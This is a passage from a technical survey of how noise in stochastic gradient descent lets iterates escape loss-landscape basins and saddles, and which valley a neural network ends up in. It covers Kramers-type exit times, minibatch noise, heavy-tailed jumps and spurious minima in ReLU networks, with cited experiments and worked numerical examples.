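Berglund describes the run as a series of attempts to leave the basin, most of which end with the iterate back near the minimum. The mean number of attempts is the inverse of the probability that one succeeds, so the mean time has the same exponent as in Kramers' formula. The argument does not give the factor in front of the exponential. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) applies the argument to a diffusion model of SGD and finds that leaving a minimum takes about e^(C/η) steps for some constant C.

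Noise strongly favors the lowest pass only when D is small. Suppose a valley has two passes of equal width, with barriers of 0.25 and 0.30. The iterate leaves over the lower pass only 2.7 times as often as over the higher one when D = 0.05, but about 150 times as often when D = 0.01.

### When the diffusion gives the wrong time

The diffusion approximation is reliable over a fixed span of time. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) extends this to times of order log(1/η) for non-convex losses. But leaving a basin takes far longer, a time exponential in 1/η, and Azizian and colleagues (2024) point out that known bounds on the gap between SGD and the diffusion are useless over such times.

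The approximation can predict an exit that never happens. Suppose the noise in the double well is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, as can happen with two data points and a batch size of one. The slope between 0 and 1 reaches a magnitude of 0.385, which is larger than the noise. With η = 0.1, an iterate that starts at +1 never falls below about 0.786, where the slope cancels the strongest push toward 0. The diffusion with the same variance eventually crosses the barrier at 0, after about 10²⁵ units of time on average.

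If the noise is +1 or −1 instead, SGD can cross, but the diffusion's exponent is still wrong. The probability that the noise averages v over n steps falls like e^(−nℓ(v)), where the function ℓ depends on the whole distribution of the noise. The diffusion uses the Gaussian formula, ℓ(v) = v²/(2σ²), for every kind of noise. This is accurate when v is small, but the average push needed to climb a slope does not shrink with η, so reducing η does not remove the error.

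For noise of ±1, the correct exponent in the double well is about 0.538/η, but the diffusion approximation gives 0.5/η, so it underestimates the exit time by a factor of about 1.5 at η = 0.1 and about 43 at η = 0.01. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, the two exponents agree in the limit of small η, so the figures for the noisy double well still hold.

### The time to reach the global minimum

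Azizian and colleagues (2025) apply large deviations theory directly to SGD with a constant step size, without using the diffusion. They ask how many steps SGD takes to come close to a global minimum. They assume that the points of zero gradient form a finite number of connected pieces, that the curvature is bounded, and that both the loss and the length of its gradient grow without limit far from the origin. The noise must average to zero, act in every direction and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It must also be strong enough for SGD to get from any piece to any other, which rules out cases like the noise of ±0.3.

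They then build a graph whose nodes are the pieces of zero gradient. Each link has a cost, which is the cost of the cheapest path from one piece to the next. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, moving from p to a neighbouring piece q costs

2 max(f(q) − f(p), 0)/σ²,

so moving downhill is free. Combining the costs over routes through the graph gives a number E that depends on the start. For any tolerance ε > 0, they prove that if η is small enough, the mean number of steps satisfies

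e^((E−ε)/η) ≤ E[τ] ≤ e^((E+ε)/η).

The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby iterates strongly enough. E is zero for every starting point if and only if every local minimum is global. In that case, the time grows more slowly than exponentially. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* mentions wide networks as a case where every local minimum can be global.

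The barrier between the start and the global minimum does not always determine E. For example, suppose there are three valleys in a row, with the start in the middle one and the global minimum in the left one. If heights are measured in units of D from the floor of the middle valley, the left pass is at 10, the right pass is at 8, and the floor of the right valley is at −4.

Reaching the goal takes about e¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 million. The iterate crosses the lower right pass about e² ≈ 7 times for each crossing of the left one, and each time it must climb 12 units to return, which takes about e¹² ≈ 160,000. The exponent 14 is the climb from the floor of the right valley to the left pass, even though that valley lies in the opposite direction from the goal. Considering only the left pass would give a time of about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

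A higher right pass does not change this result. With the pass at 12, only about one run in seven enters the right valley before reaching the goal, but leaving that valley takes a time of about e¹⁶, so the mean time to reach the goal is still about e¹⁴. A few very long runs raise the mean far above the time most runs take. Berglund describes the same effect in another landscape with three wells.

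Azizian and colleagues tested their formula on the three-hump camel function, whose three valleys also lie in a row. They used Gaussian noise with σ = 50 and ran SGD 500 times at each step size, starting near the middle minimum. The logarithm of the mean number of steps to reach the global minimum rose almost linearly with 1/η. A line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best straight line. The times formed two clusters, which roughly matched the runs that went straight to the global minimum and those that first fell into the valley on the far side. This is good evidence for the exponent, but the test used a two-parameter problem and the kind of noise the formula assumes.

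### Shrinking steps and trapping

With a constant step size, Gaussian noise eventually carries the iterate out of every valley. If the steps shrink fast enough, the iterate leaves only a limited number of times. A step of size ηₖ lasts for a time ηₖ, and in that time an iterate near a minimum has a chance of crossing of roughly

(ηₖ/C) · e^(−2Δf/(ηₖσ²)),

where C is the factor in front of the exponential in Kramers' formula. If the sum of these chances over all steps is finite, so is the expected number of crossings, and the iterate eventually stays in one valley.

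For ηₖ = 1/k, the exponential becomes e^(−2kΔf/σ²), and the sum converges very quickly. In the double well with σ = 1, an iterate near a minimum at step 10, when the step size is 0.1, has about a 0.03% chance of ever crossing again. With ηₖ = 1/√k, the step size doesn't fall to 0.1 until step 100, and the chance of a later crossing is then about 0.6%. The chance is higher because the slower schedule spends more steps at step sizes near 0.1.

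*Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (Qian and Krishnamurthy, 2024) credits Harold Kushner with beginning the large deviations analysis of such methods, with Gaussian noise and steps of (n + 1)^(−ρ), where 0 < ρ ≤ 1. *Finite Sample and Large Deviations Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (Yin and Krishnamurthy, 2024) argues informally that, for steps of 1/n and a convex loss, an iterate close to the minimum late in a run leaves the minimum's neighbourhood with exponentially small probability. This agrees with the sum above.

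The iterate keeps crossing barriers forever only if the step size falls extremely slowly. If ηₖ = c/ln k, the exponential becomes k^(−2Δf/(cσ²)), and the sum is infinite when c is at least 2Δf/σ². Suppose σ = 1 and the barrier rises 0.2 above a shallow valley and 0.3 above a deeper one. With c between 0.4 and 0.6, the iterate always leaves the shallow valley but leaves the deep one only finitely many times, so it ends up in the deep valley.

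Simulated annealing is a search method that makes random moves and accepts a rise of Δ in the loss with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb needed to reach a lower state. In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved that, with T = c/log(k + 1) after k steps on a finite set of states, the search converges in probability to the global minima exactly when c is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global.

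The schedule this guarantee requires is too slow for SGD. With ηₖ = 0.5/ln k, the step size reaches 0.01 only after e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ steps. Any practical schedule shrinks the step size faster, so the iterate can get trapped in a valley that does not contain the global minimum.

Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, bound the chance that SGD starts in a good basin and stays there. They use steps of a/n^ρ, with ρ between 2/3 and 1 and a small enough, batches of size M, and K independent runs from random starts in a bounded region. The global minima may form a smooth curve or surface near which the loss curves upwards in every direction leading away from it. The probability that no run is within a distance δ of this set after n steps is at most

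[κ + c(1/(δ²n^ρ) + n^(1−ρ)/√M)]^K.

The number κ, which is below 1, accounts for starts outside the basin and part of the chance of leaving it. The term 1/(δ²n^ρ) shrinks as the steps shrink. The last term grows with n, so the batch size M must increase like n^(2−2ρ) to keep the iterates from leaving. With ρ = 0.8, a run ten times as long needs batches about 2.5 times as large. Repeating the run helps more. If the bracket is 0.7, ten runs reduce the chance of failure to below 3%.

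This growth with n is probably an artifact of the proof. With constant steps and Gaussian noise, a run of SGD eventually leaves its basin with probability one. Fehrman and colleagues remark that this is true of every SGD run, but with steps of a/n^ρ the crossing probabilities have a finite sum, so a run can stay in its basin forever.

### Leaving a saddle

Noise moves an iterate off a typical saddle quickly because the slope helps it. Near a saddle with curvature −m in one direction, the gradient magnifies any displacement x along that direction. If the iterate starts exactly at the saddle, the variance of x after time t is

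(D/m)(e^(2mt) − 1).

It reaches 1 after a time of about ln(m/D)/(2m), which grows only logarithmically in 1/D. At the top of the double well with σ = 1, this takes about 15 steps for η = 0.1 and about 265 for η = 0.01. Crossing from one minimum to the other takes about 6,600 and 2 × 10²⁴ steps for the same two step sizes. Cutting the step size to a tenth makes leaving the top about 18 times slower but crossing the barrier impossible in practice.

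*Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2017) also finds that escape takes polynomial time at a saddle and exponential time at a minimum. *A Diffusion Approximation Theory of Momentum SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) finds that momentum speeds up escape. If μ is the weight on past steps, the variance grows 1/(1 − μ) times as fast, which is ten times as fast for μ = 0.9.

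Flatter saddles can hold an iterate for much longer. At the top of the loss −x⁴, the noise has to carry the iterate a distance of about D^(1/4) before the slope dominates, which takes a time of order D^(−1/2) rather than one logarithmic in D. With many parameters, the loss may fall only if many of them change together. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that guarantees of escape in polynomial time cover only strict saddles. They study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. When one of these networks learns whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd or even, it can meet a saddle where every term of the Taylor expansion that could lower the loss has order at least n/2. The loss around this saddle becomes exponentially flat as n grows, so training can stall there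 even without a barrier.

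## What minibatch noise does in practice

Kramers' formula assumes that noise is equally strong at every position and in every direction. Minibatch noise varies with both because it comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. Depending on the minimum, this variation can make escape impossible or cause it within a hundred steps.

### The ratio of step size to batch size

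Runs of SGD with the same ratio of step size η to batch size b approximate the same diffusion. If η and b are both multiplied by five, each step covers five times as much time and uses five times as many examples, so the runs should match epoch for epoch. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, using CIFAR-10 and VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. A run with η = 0.001 and batches of 128 had a similar learning curve to one with η = 0.005 and batches of 640. When they raised the batch size from 50, multiplying η by the same factor reproduced the original curve better than multiplying it by the factor's square root.

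The ratio also affects where training ends. The same researchers trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, with η between 0.005 and 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000. Among networks that fitted nearly all the training images, higher ratios were associated with lower sharpness and better accuracy on new images. In another experiment, they repeatedly raised and lowered either the step size or the batch size while training VGG-11. These runs had a sharpness between 9 and 11, compared with 19.5 for constant settings, and their test accuracy was about two percentage points higher. Varying the batch size worked as well as varying the step size, which suggests that noise was the cause. However, the valley a run ended in cannot be determined from sharpness and accuracy.

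The rule fails if the steps or batches are too large. Jastrzębski and colleagues started from η = 0.1 and b = 50 and multiplied both by a growing factor. The learning curves separated once the factor was large enough, and a smaller factor was enough when the training set was smaller. One reason is that the diffusion approximation becomes inaccurate for large steps, even if η/b stays the same. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, find that the rule also fails for small batches. Numerical experiments by Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, suggest that the Hessian and the gradient covariance both matter, and that the relationship found by Jastrzębski and colleagues may not hold beyond a special case.

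### Why the noise follows the curvature

For a squared loss, a short calculation gives both the direction and the strength of the noise. Let pᵢ(θ) be the model's prediction for example i and rᵢ its error, so that fᵢ = rᵢ²/2 and ∇fᵢ = rᵢ∇pᵢ. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so the covariance of the gradient across examples is approximately

G ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ² ∇pᵢ∇pᵢᵀ.

The Hessian is approximately

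H ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇pᵢ∇pᵢᵀ,

if we drop a term that multiplies the errors by second derivatives of the predictions. The two sums differ only in the weights rᵢ². Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, assume that the size of an example's error is unrelated to the gradient of its prediction. We can then replace each weight with the average of rᵢ², which is 2f, and obtain

G ≈ 2f(θ)H.

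For batches of b examples, the noise covariance is 2f(θ)H/b. The noise is therefore strongest along sharp directions and shrinks as the loss approaches zero.

Mori and colleagues checked the assumption on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. The weighted sum and its approximation had similar eigenvalues throughout training, except for extremely small ones. In larger networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise fell roughly in proportion to the loss late in training, but not early on, because the gradients of the predictions were still changing.

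Many papers omit the factor 2f and use G ≈ H. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the elements of the noise covariance with those of H/b in a trained three-layer network and found a correlation of up to 0.999. G = H holds when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model reproduces the true distribution of the data. For a squared loss with errors of variance 1, f is ½, so the two formulas agree.

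The gradient noise covariance G and the Hessian H differ when a network fits every example perfectly. The errors rᵢ are then zero, so the gradients ∇fᵢ are zero and G is zero, while H generally is not. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive that the average loss around a minimum is η/(4b) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, assuming both that G = H and that the loss at the minimum is zero. These assumptions conflict at an exact fit, so the formula cannot explain why networks that fit their data perfectly end in flat regions.

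There is also no minibatch noise along most directions when a network has more parameters than examples. Barbieri and colleagues point out that the gradients of n examples differ from their average along at most n − 1 directions. A network with 11,330 weights and 1,200 training images therefore has no minibatch noise along at least 10,131 directions at any given point.

### Noise in sharp directions

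Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network of exactly this size. They first asked how fast different kinds of noise raise the loss from a minimum. After a short time t, the displacement has covariance ηtG/b, so the loss has risen on average by

(ηt/2b) Tr(HG),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and 99 others have curvature 0.01. If the total variance is the same, noise proportional to the Hessian raises the loss about 98 times as fast as noise spread evenly over all directions.

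Zhu and colleagues trained a network on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels. They ran full gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until the network fitted all the labels, and then continued from that point with several methods at η = 0.07. SGD with batches of 20 moved to a flatter region with better test accuracy. Full gradient descent with artificial noise did the same if the noise lay along the sharpest directions or along the strongest directions of the minibatch noise. It stayed trapped when noise of the same total strength was spread evenly over all directions.

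This is good evidence that the direction of the noise matters, but it does not show that SGD crossed a pass, because Zhu and colleagues measured sharpness and accuracy, which can also change along a valley floor. Their formula has a similar limit, since a rapid initial rise in loss doesn't guarantee that the iterate will reach the rim.

Xie and colleagues derive an exit time for noise with covariance H/b. Let h be the curvature at the minimum along the exit direction, and λ₁ the negative eigenvalue at the pass. Their formula is

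E[τ] ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) exp[(2bΔf/η)(s/h + (1 − s)/|λ₁|)].

The noise is proportional to h near the minimum and to |λ₁| near the pass, and the number s, between 0 and 1, sets how the climb is divided between these two parts. With minibatch noise, the curvature h of the minimum appears in the exponent, whereas with constant noise it appears only in front of the exponential. If s = ½, λ₁ = −1 and 2bΔf/η = 20, raising h from 2 to 4 makes the exit about 12 times faster, compared with 1.4 times faster under constant noise in one dimension.

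To test the formula, they simulated 100 exits at each setting, on a ten-parameter test function and on small networks. The logarithm of the exit time rose linearly with the batch size b and with 1/η, where η is the step size, as predicted. They varied the sharpness by replacing f(θ) with f(√k θ), which multiplies every curvature by k and leaves the barrier unchanged. But SGD with step size η on the new loss follows the same path, in rescaled units, as SGD with step size kη on the old one. In the networks, the sharpness test therefore repeats the step-size test and adds no separate evidence that SGD tends to settle in flat minima.

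### A power law instead of an exponential

If the noise fades with the loss, the exit time depends on the ratio of two losses instead of their difference. In one dimension, the noise formula of Mori and colleagues gives a diffusion strength of D(u) = ηhf(u)/b, where h is the curvature at the minimum. With constant noise, the exponent in Kramers' formula is the barrier divided by D. When D varies, each small part of the climb has its own D, so the exponent becomes an integral from the minimum to the pass:

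∫ f′/D du = (b/(ηh)) ∫ f′/f du = (b/(ηh)) ln(f(pass)/f(minimum)).

The exponential of a logarithm is a power. The full formula for the exit rate is

√(h|λ₁|)/(2π) · [f(pass)/f(minimum)]^−(b/(ηh) + 1 − n_s/2),

where n_s is the number of sharp directions at the minimum.

Adding a constant to the double well changes neither the slope nor the barrier, so under constant noise the exit time stays the same. The table uses the power law with η/b = 0.1, h = 2 and one sharp direction.

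| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the pass | Mean time to the other minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 85,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 270 million |
| 0 | 0.25 | never |

SGD started at a minimum that fits every example perfectly never moves, whatever the step size or batch. An iterate in a valley where the fit is poor can leave quickly, even over a pass of the same height. This kind of noise therefore favours valleys with low loss more strongly than constant noise does.

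To test the power law in a network, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on 10,000 digits until the loss levelled off at about 0.035. They then continued with batches of 10 and measured the average time, over 100 runs, for the loss to first exceed various multiples of that level. The times followed a power law whose exponent matched the theory with the measured sharpness, h = 95.6, and n_s = 9. The eigenvalues suggested only that n_s was around 10, so the researchers chose 9 to fit the data. The experiment measured how long the loss took to climb, but no run had to cross a pass.

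The formula also implies that the iterate cannot stay in a minimum with too many sharp directions, because the exponent changes sign when n_s exceeds 2(b/(ηh) + 1). For this network, that would happen at η ≈ 0.030. Full gradient descent already becomes unstable at that minimum when η exceeds 2/95.6 ≈ 0.021, so the limit excludes no additional step sizes. The formula describes a continuous diffusion, so it leaves out the instability caused by large steps.

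### Minima that noise makes unstable

A perfect fit removes minibatch noise only at the minimum itself. Away from the minimum, the examples' gradients differ again, and the noise grows with distance. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E showed in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018) that this noise can make SGD leave a minimum where full-batch gradient descent would stay.

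Suppose a model with one parameter u fits two data points perfectly at u = 0, where their losses have curvatures 0 and 4, so the full loss, which is their average, has curvature 2. With step size η = 0.6, full gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − 2η = −0.2 at each step and converges quickly. With batches of one, SGD multiplies u by either 1 or 1 − 4η = −1.4, with equal probability. The distance from the minimum grows by a typical factor of √1.4 ≈ 1.18 per step, so an iterate that starts a millionth away reaches a distance of 1 after about 80 steps.

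In general, let a be the mean of the examples' curvatures and s² their variance. With fresh samples at each step, the average squared distance changes by the factor

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/b.

Near a one-dimensional quadratic minimum, the expected squared distance to the minimum shrinks under SGD if η(a² + s²/b) < 2a, where η is the step size, a is the mean curvature across examples, s² is the variance of that curvature, and b is the batch size, with examples drawn with replacement. Full gradient descent requires only ηa < 2. For two examples with curvatures 0 and 4, η must be below 0.5 for batches of one, 0.8 for batches of four, and 1 for the full gradient. A minimum can therefore be flat enough for gradient descent to be stable but unstable for SGD at the same step size if a few examples have much sharper losses than the rest.

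The average squared distance from the minimum can be misleading because a few rare runs may dominate it. Suppose nine examples have curvature 1, one has curvature 6, and the step size η is 0.8 with batches of one. The average grows by 48% per step, yet almost every run of this linear model converges. In a real loss, the rare large excursions could carry an iterate out of the valley before it can move back toward the minimum.

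The time SGD takes to exit through instability grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance and, unlike the exit time in Kramers' formula, doesn't depend on a barrier. Instability may explain why SGD left the almost perfect fit in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the noise at the minimum was weak. As with full gradient descent, SGD may stay in the valley even when the minimum is unstable.

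Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, report that neural networks settle near a limit of this kind. They measured the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient. During SGD training, the average of this curvature over minibatches rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the sharpness of the full loss remained lower. In the two-point example, this average is 4, twice the full sharpness, and it equals 2/η at the limit η = 0.5.

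### Single large jumps

In the accounts so far, SGD leaves a basin through many small displacements. If the noise has heavy tails, so that very large values are not extremely rare, a single step can be enough. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) models minibatch noise with α-stable distributions. When the tail index α is below 2, the density falls like 1/|x|^(α+1) for large |x| and the variance is infinite. The Gaussian is the case α = 2.

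Let w be the distance from the minimum to the edge of the valley, and let ε be the scale of the noise. Jumps longer than w arrive at a rate proportional to (ε/w)^α. Between large jumps, the gradient keeps the iterate near the minimum, so for weak noise the mean exit time is proportional to

(w/ε)^α.

With heavy-tailed noise, the formula for the exit time does not include the barrier height, because the iterate jumps over the ridge without climbing it. If the tail index α is 1.5, an iterate stays about 2.8 times as long in a valley that is twice as wide, and cutting the noise scale to a tenth makes it stay about 32 times as long. With Gaussian noise, the same cut multiplies the exponent in the exit time by 100, so a time of e⁵ becomes e⁵⁰⁰.

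Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α in fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the estimates were far below 2. On CIFAR-10 they were between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks, and larger batches barely changed them. In one run, α reached its lowest value after about 1,000 steps, just as accuracy suddenly dropped and then recovered. They interpreted this as a jump but could not tell whether it led to another basin or to a better part of the same one.

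Xie and colleagues object that these estimates pool the noise of all parameters as if every parameter had the same noise distribution. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances can look heavy-tailed. If 99% of the parameters have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 and the other 1% have standard deviation 1, about 0.3% of the pooled values lie more than ten overall standard deviations from zero. A single Gaussian would almost never produce such values. Pooling could also explain why the batch size made so little difference, since a larger batch shrinks all the variances by the same factor and leaves the shape of the mixture unchanged.

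Xie and colleagues compared whole noise vectors across minibatches at fixed weights and found that the distribution of their lengths was close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16. They found similar results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but did not settle whether this holds for very small batches. Their objection is convincing for ordinary batch sizes. Strictly, the variance also cannot be infinite, because a finite dataset has only finitely many minibatches.

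The iterate can make unusually large excursions even when the noise at each step is not heavy-tailed. Mori and colleagues model one-parameter linear regression with Gaussian noise and find that the iterate's long-run density still follows a power law, proportional to f(θ)^−(1 + b/(ηh)). The excursions arise because the noise grows with the loss, so it is stronger once the iterate has moved away from the minimum.

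### Descent on a blurred loss

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, explain how noise can make narrow valleys irrelevant instead of asking how long an iterate stays in them. They split each SGD step into a gradient part and a noise part. Let y(k) be the point after the gradient part:

y(k) = θ(k) − η∇f(θ(k)), so that θ(k+1) = y(k) − ηξ(k).

Applying the next gradient part gives

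y(k+1) = y(k) − ηξ(k) − η∇f(y(k) − ηξ(k)).

The noise averages to zero, so the average of y(k+1) over ξ(k) is

y(k) − η∇g(y(k)), where g(y) = E[f(y − ηξ(k))].

On average, y therefore takes a gradient descent step on g, a blurred version of the loss that replaces the value at each point with an average over its neighbourhood. The width of the blur is the typical length of ηξ. The blur removes features much narrower than this but keeps wide valleys.

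For example, the loss u²/2 − cos(10u)/10 is a rippled bowl with minima at 0 and about ±0.57. With noise of standard deviation 7.5, a step size of 0.04 gives a Gaussian blur of width 0.3, which multiplies the ripple by e^−4.5 ≈ 0.011 and leaves only the minimum at 0. A step size of 0.004 gives a blur of width 0.03, which multiplies the ripple by 0.96 and leaves all three minima.

Their theorem requires the blurred loss to be one-point strongly convex towards a target θ*, with strength c. The original loss may have many other minima. The noise must never be longer than some r, the curvature of f must be at most L, and η must be below 1/(2L), c/L² and 1/(2c). After enough steps, y is then within a distance R of the target with probability at least one half, where

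R² = 20η²r²(1 + ηL)²/(2ηc − η²L²).

SGD also stays near the target for a chosen number of further steps, within a distance that grows slowly with that number. With η below 1/(2L), full gradient descent is stable at every minimum, so any escape from a minimum here is due to noise, unlike the expulsion that Mohtashami and colleagues describe.

Under these conditions, η must be large enough to blur the loss sufficiently but small enough to satisfy the curvature limits, and for some losses there may be no such value. The guarantee is also loose. The denominator in R² is below 1, so R is always more than 4.5 times ηr, the longest displacement that noise can cause in one step. In the rippled bowl with η = 0.04, the blur has width 0.3, but the iterate wanders roughly 1 to either side of 0, past both of the other minima. It settles in the central valley only if the steps shrink at a suitable pace.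 Kleinberg and colleagues recommend shrinking them in stages, so that each stage starts in a smaller region where the loss has a better shape.

They looked for the required shape in two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the start of each epoch, they checked whether the negative gradient had a positive inner product with the direction to the final iterate. It did in all five runs of each setting, except early in training for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. It also did at 100 random points within a distance of 0.5 of each iterate they examined. VGG networks of similar size did not show the pattern.

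The results show that the loss near these paths has a favourable shape, but not that blurring plays a part, because the gradients at individual points already led towards the final iterate before any averaging. Some agreement is also automatic, since the remaining steps of a run must add up to the displacement from the current iterate to the last one. To reduce this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues trained 50 copies of a small ResNet that shared their first ten epochs, and compared gradients from every run with the end points of all the others. All but 2 of the 343,000 inner products were positive, although the end points were at least 40 apart. The favourable shape therefore extends well beyond a single path, but it does not lead every run to the same minimum.

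### Whether noise chooses the valley in large networks

There is good evidence that noisier training ends in flatter regions, but much less evidence that noise carries iterates over the barriers between basins. Şimşekli and colleagues cite observations that SGD crosses no barriers, except perhaps very early in training. Xie and colleagues cite the discovery of almost flat paths between trained networks, but note that minibatch noise hardly moves an iterate along them. Other effects could still move it along these paths, such as the drift towards lower sharpness at the edge of stability. A run could therefore reach a flatter end point without leaving its valley.

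In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network needs minibatch noise to generalize well. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient. When they changed nothing else, accuracy was much worse than with SGD. When they also trained for more steps, limited the length of the gradient and penalized the squared gradients of separate batches, the network matched SGD, with more than 95% accuracy on held-out images.

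The penalty explains part of this result. The average squared length of a minibatch gradient is

E‖g‖² = ‖∇f‖² + Tr(G)/b,

so the penalty favours places where the examples agree and minibatch noise would be weak. It reproduces a preference that noise may otherwise create. The experiment shows that randomness is unnecessary for high accuracy, but it leaves open whether noise would have changed the destination.

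Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied training that uses each example only once, as is common for language models. On image and language data, the only benefit of small batches was that each step took less computation. When they reduced the noise partway through a run, the loss quickly fell to the curve of a run that had been less noisy from the start, and the two networks' predictions became similar. They conclude that SGD in this setting takes noisy steps along roughly the path that noiseless training would follow. Comparing predictions is a stronger test than comparing accuracy, but it does not show which valley the weights are in.

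*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen et al., 2024) describes the loss in language-model pretraining as a long valley with steep walls and a river along its gently sloping floor. Large steps move the iterate quickly downstream but also make it bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss high. When the step size falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops to the level of the river.

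A simple version has 100 wall directions, each with curvature 1, and a floor along which the loss falls by 0.1 per unit of distance. The noise has standard deviation 1 in each wall direction, and the loss is zero on the floor at the start.

| Run | Loss from bouncing | Descent of the floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 | 2.63 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
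| The same, then 500 steps at η = 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.05 | −0.80 |

The large-step run has a much higher loss than the small-step run until its step size drops, after which its loss is much lower. Both runs stay in the same valley, so a sudden fall in loss after a cut in step size is not evidence that the iterate has moved to a different valley.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained small networks at η = 0.1 and cut the step size at different epochs. Runs with later cuts reached lower losses and ended farther from their starting points. They interpret this as evidence that large steps avoid bad local minima, but an iterate that travels longer down one valley before settling would also produce these results.

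The findings on each side come largely from different kinds of training. The experiments in which noise improved the end point used many passes over small datasets, sometimes with random labels that a network can only memorize. In that setting, minima that fit the training data equally well can perform differently on new data, so a drift towards flatter ones matters. In single-pass training, each batch is new and the loss stays well above zero, so noise persists to the end, but the results of Vyas and colleagues suggest that it mostly cancels out. Neither group of experiments continued from the iterates with very small steps to find which valleys they were in. Runs that start from the same point but use the data in different orders come closer to such a test.

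## Which valley a neural network reaches, and when that is settled

The choice of valley affects the training loss only if some valleys lack a global minimum. Some small networks have such valleys, even when a perfect fit exists.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a network that adds up the outputs of several neurons:

p(x) = Σ max(0, wᵢ·x), summed over the neurons i.

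Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The targets come from a fixed "teacher" network of the same form, whose k weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The "student" network learns from Gaussian inputs, and its loss is half the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs. A student whose neurons match the teacher's in any order has loss 0.

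The table gives the share of gradient descent runs that ended at a bad local minimum for each network size. Each share is based on 1,000 runs from random starts with a step size of 0.1.

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

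A run that stops moving has not necessarily reached a minimum, so Safran and Shamir proved that minima exist near these end points. Let ε be the length of the gradient at an end point θ, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue there, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance t from θ in any direction, the loss is at least

f(θ) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If λ is positive and ε is small enough, this exceeds f(θ) at some small distance r. The lowest point of f on the ball of radius r around θ then lies in the ball's interior, so it is a local minimum. A computer checked the bounds with guaranteed precision, which proved that bad minima exist for every teacher size from 6 to 20.

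In the minimum found for six neurons, five student neurons each nearly match a teacher neuron, while the sixth points mostly away from the remaining teacher neuron. The sixth would have to turn around to improve the fit, but every small change raises the loss. The fit is imperfect but not poor, with a loss of 0.025 compared with about 3.9 for a network that always outputs zero.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of such minima into saddles. One extra neuron is not always enough, since with 18 teacher neurons it still left more than a third of the runs trapped. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two or more extra neurons, but they tested students of at most 20 neurons.

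With only two neurons, the bad minima disappear. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves two results for teacher vectors at any angle up to 90°. Every point of zero gradient where both student vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

The two global minima differ only in which student neuron matches which teacher neuron. Starting from small weights, both student neurons first move towards the direction halfway between the teacher vectors, where there is a saddle, and then separate. If they start on opposite sides of the plane midway between the teacher vectors, each stays on its own side and almost always ends at the teacher vector on that side. A tiny difference at the start can therefore decide which valley the network reaches, but the trained network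 computes the same function either way.

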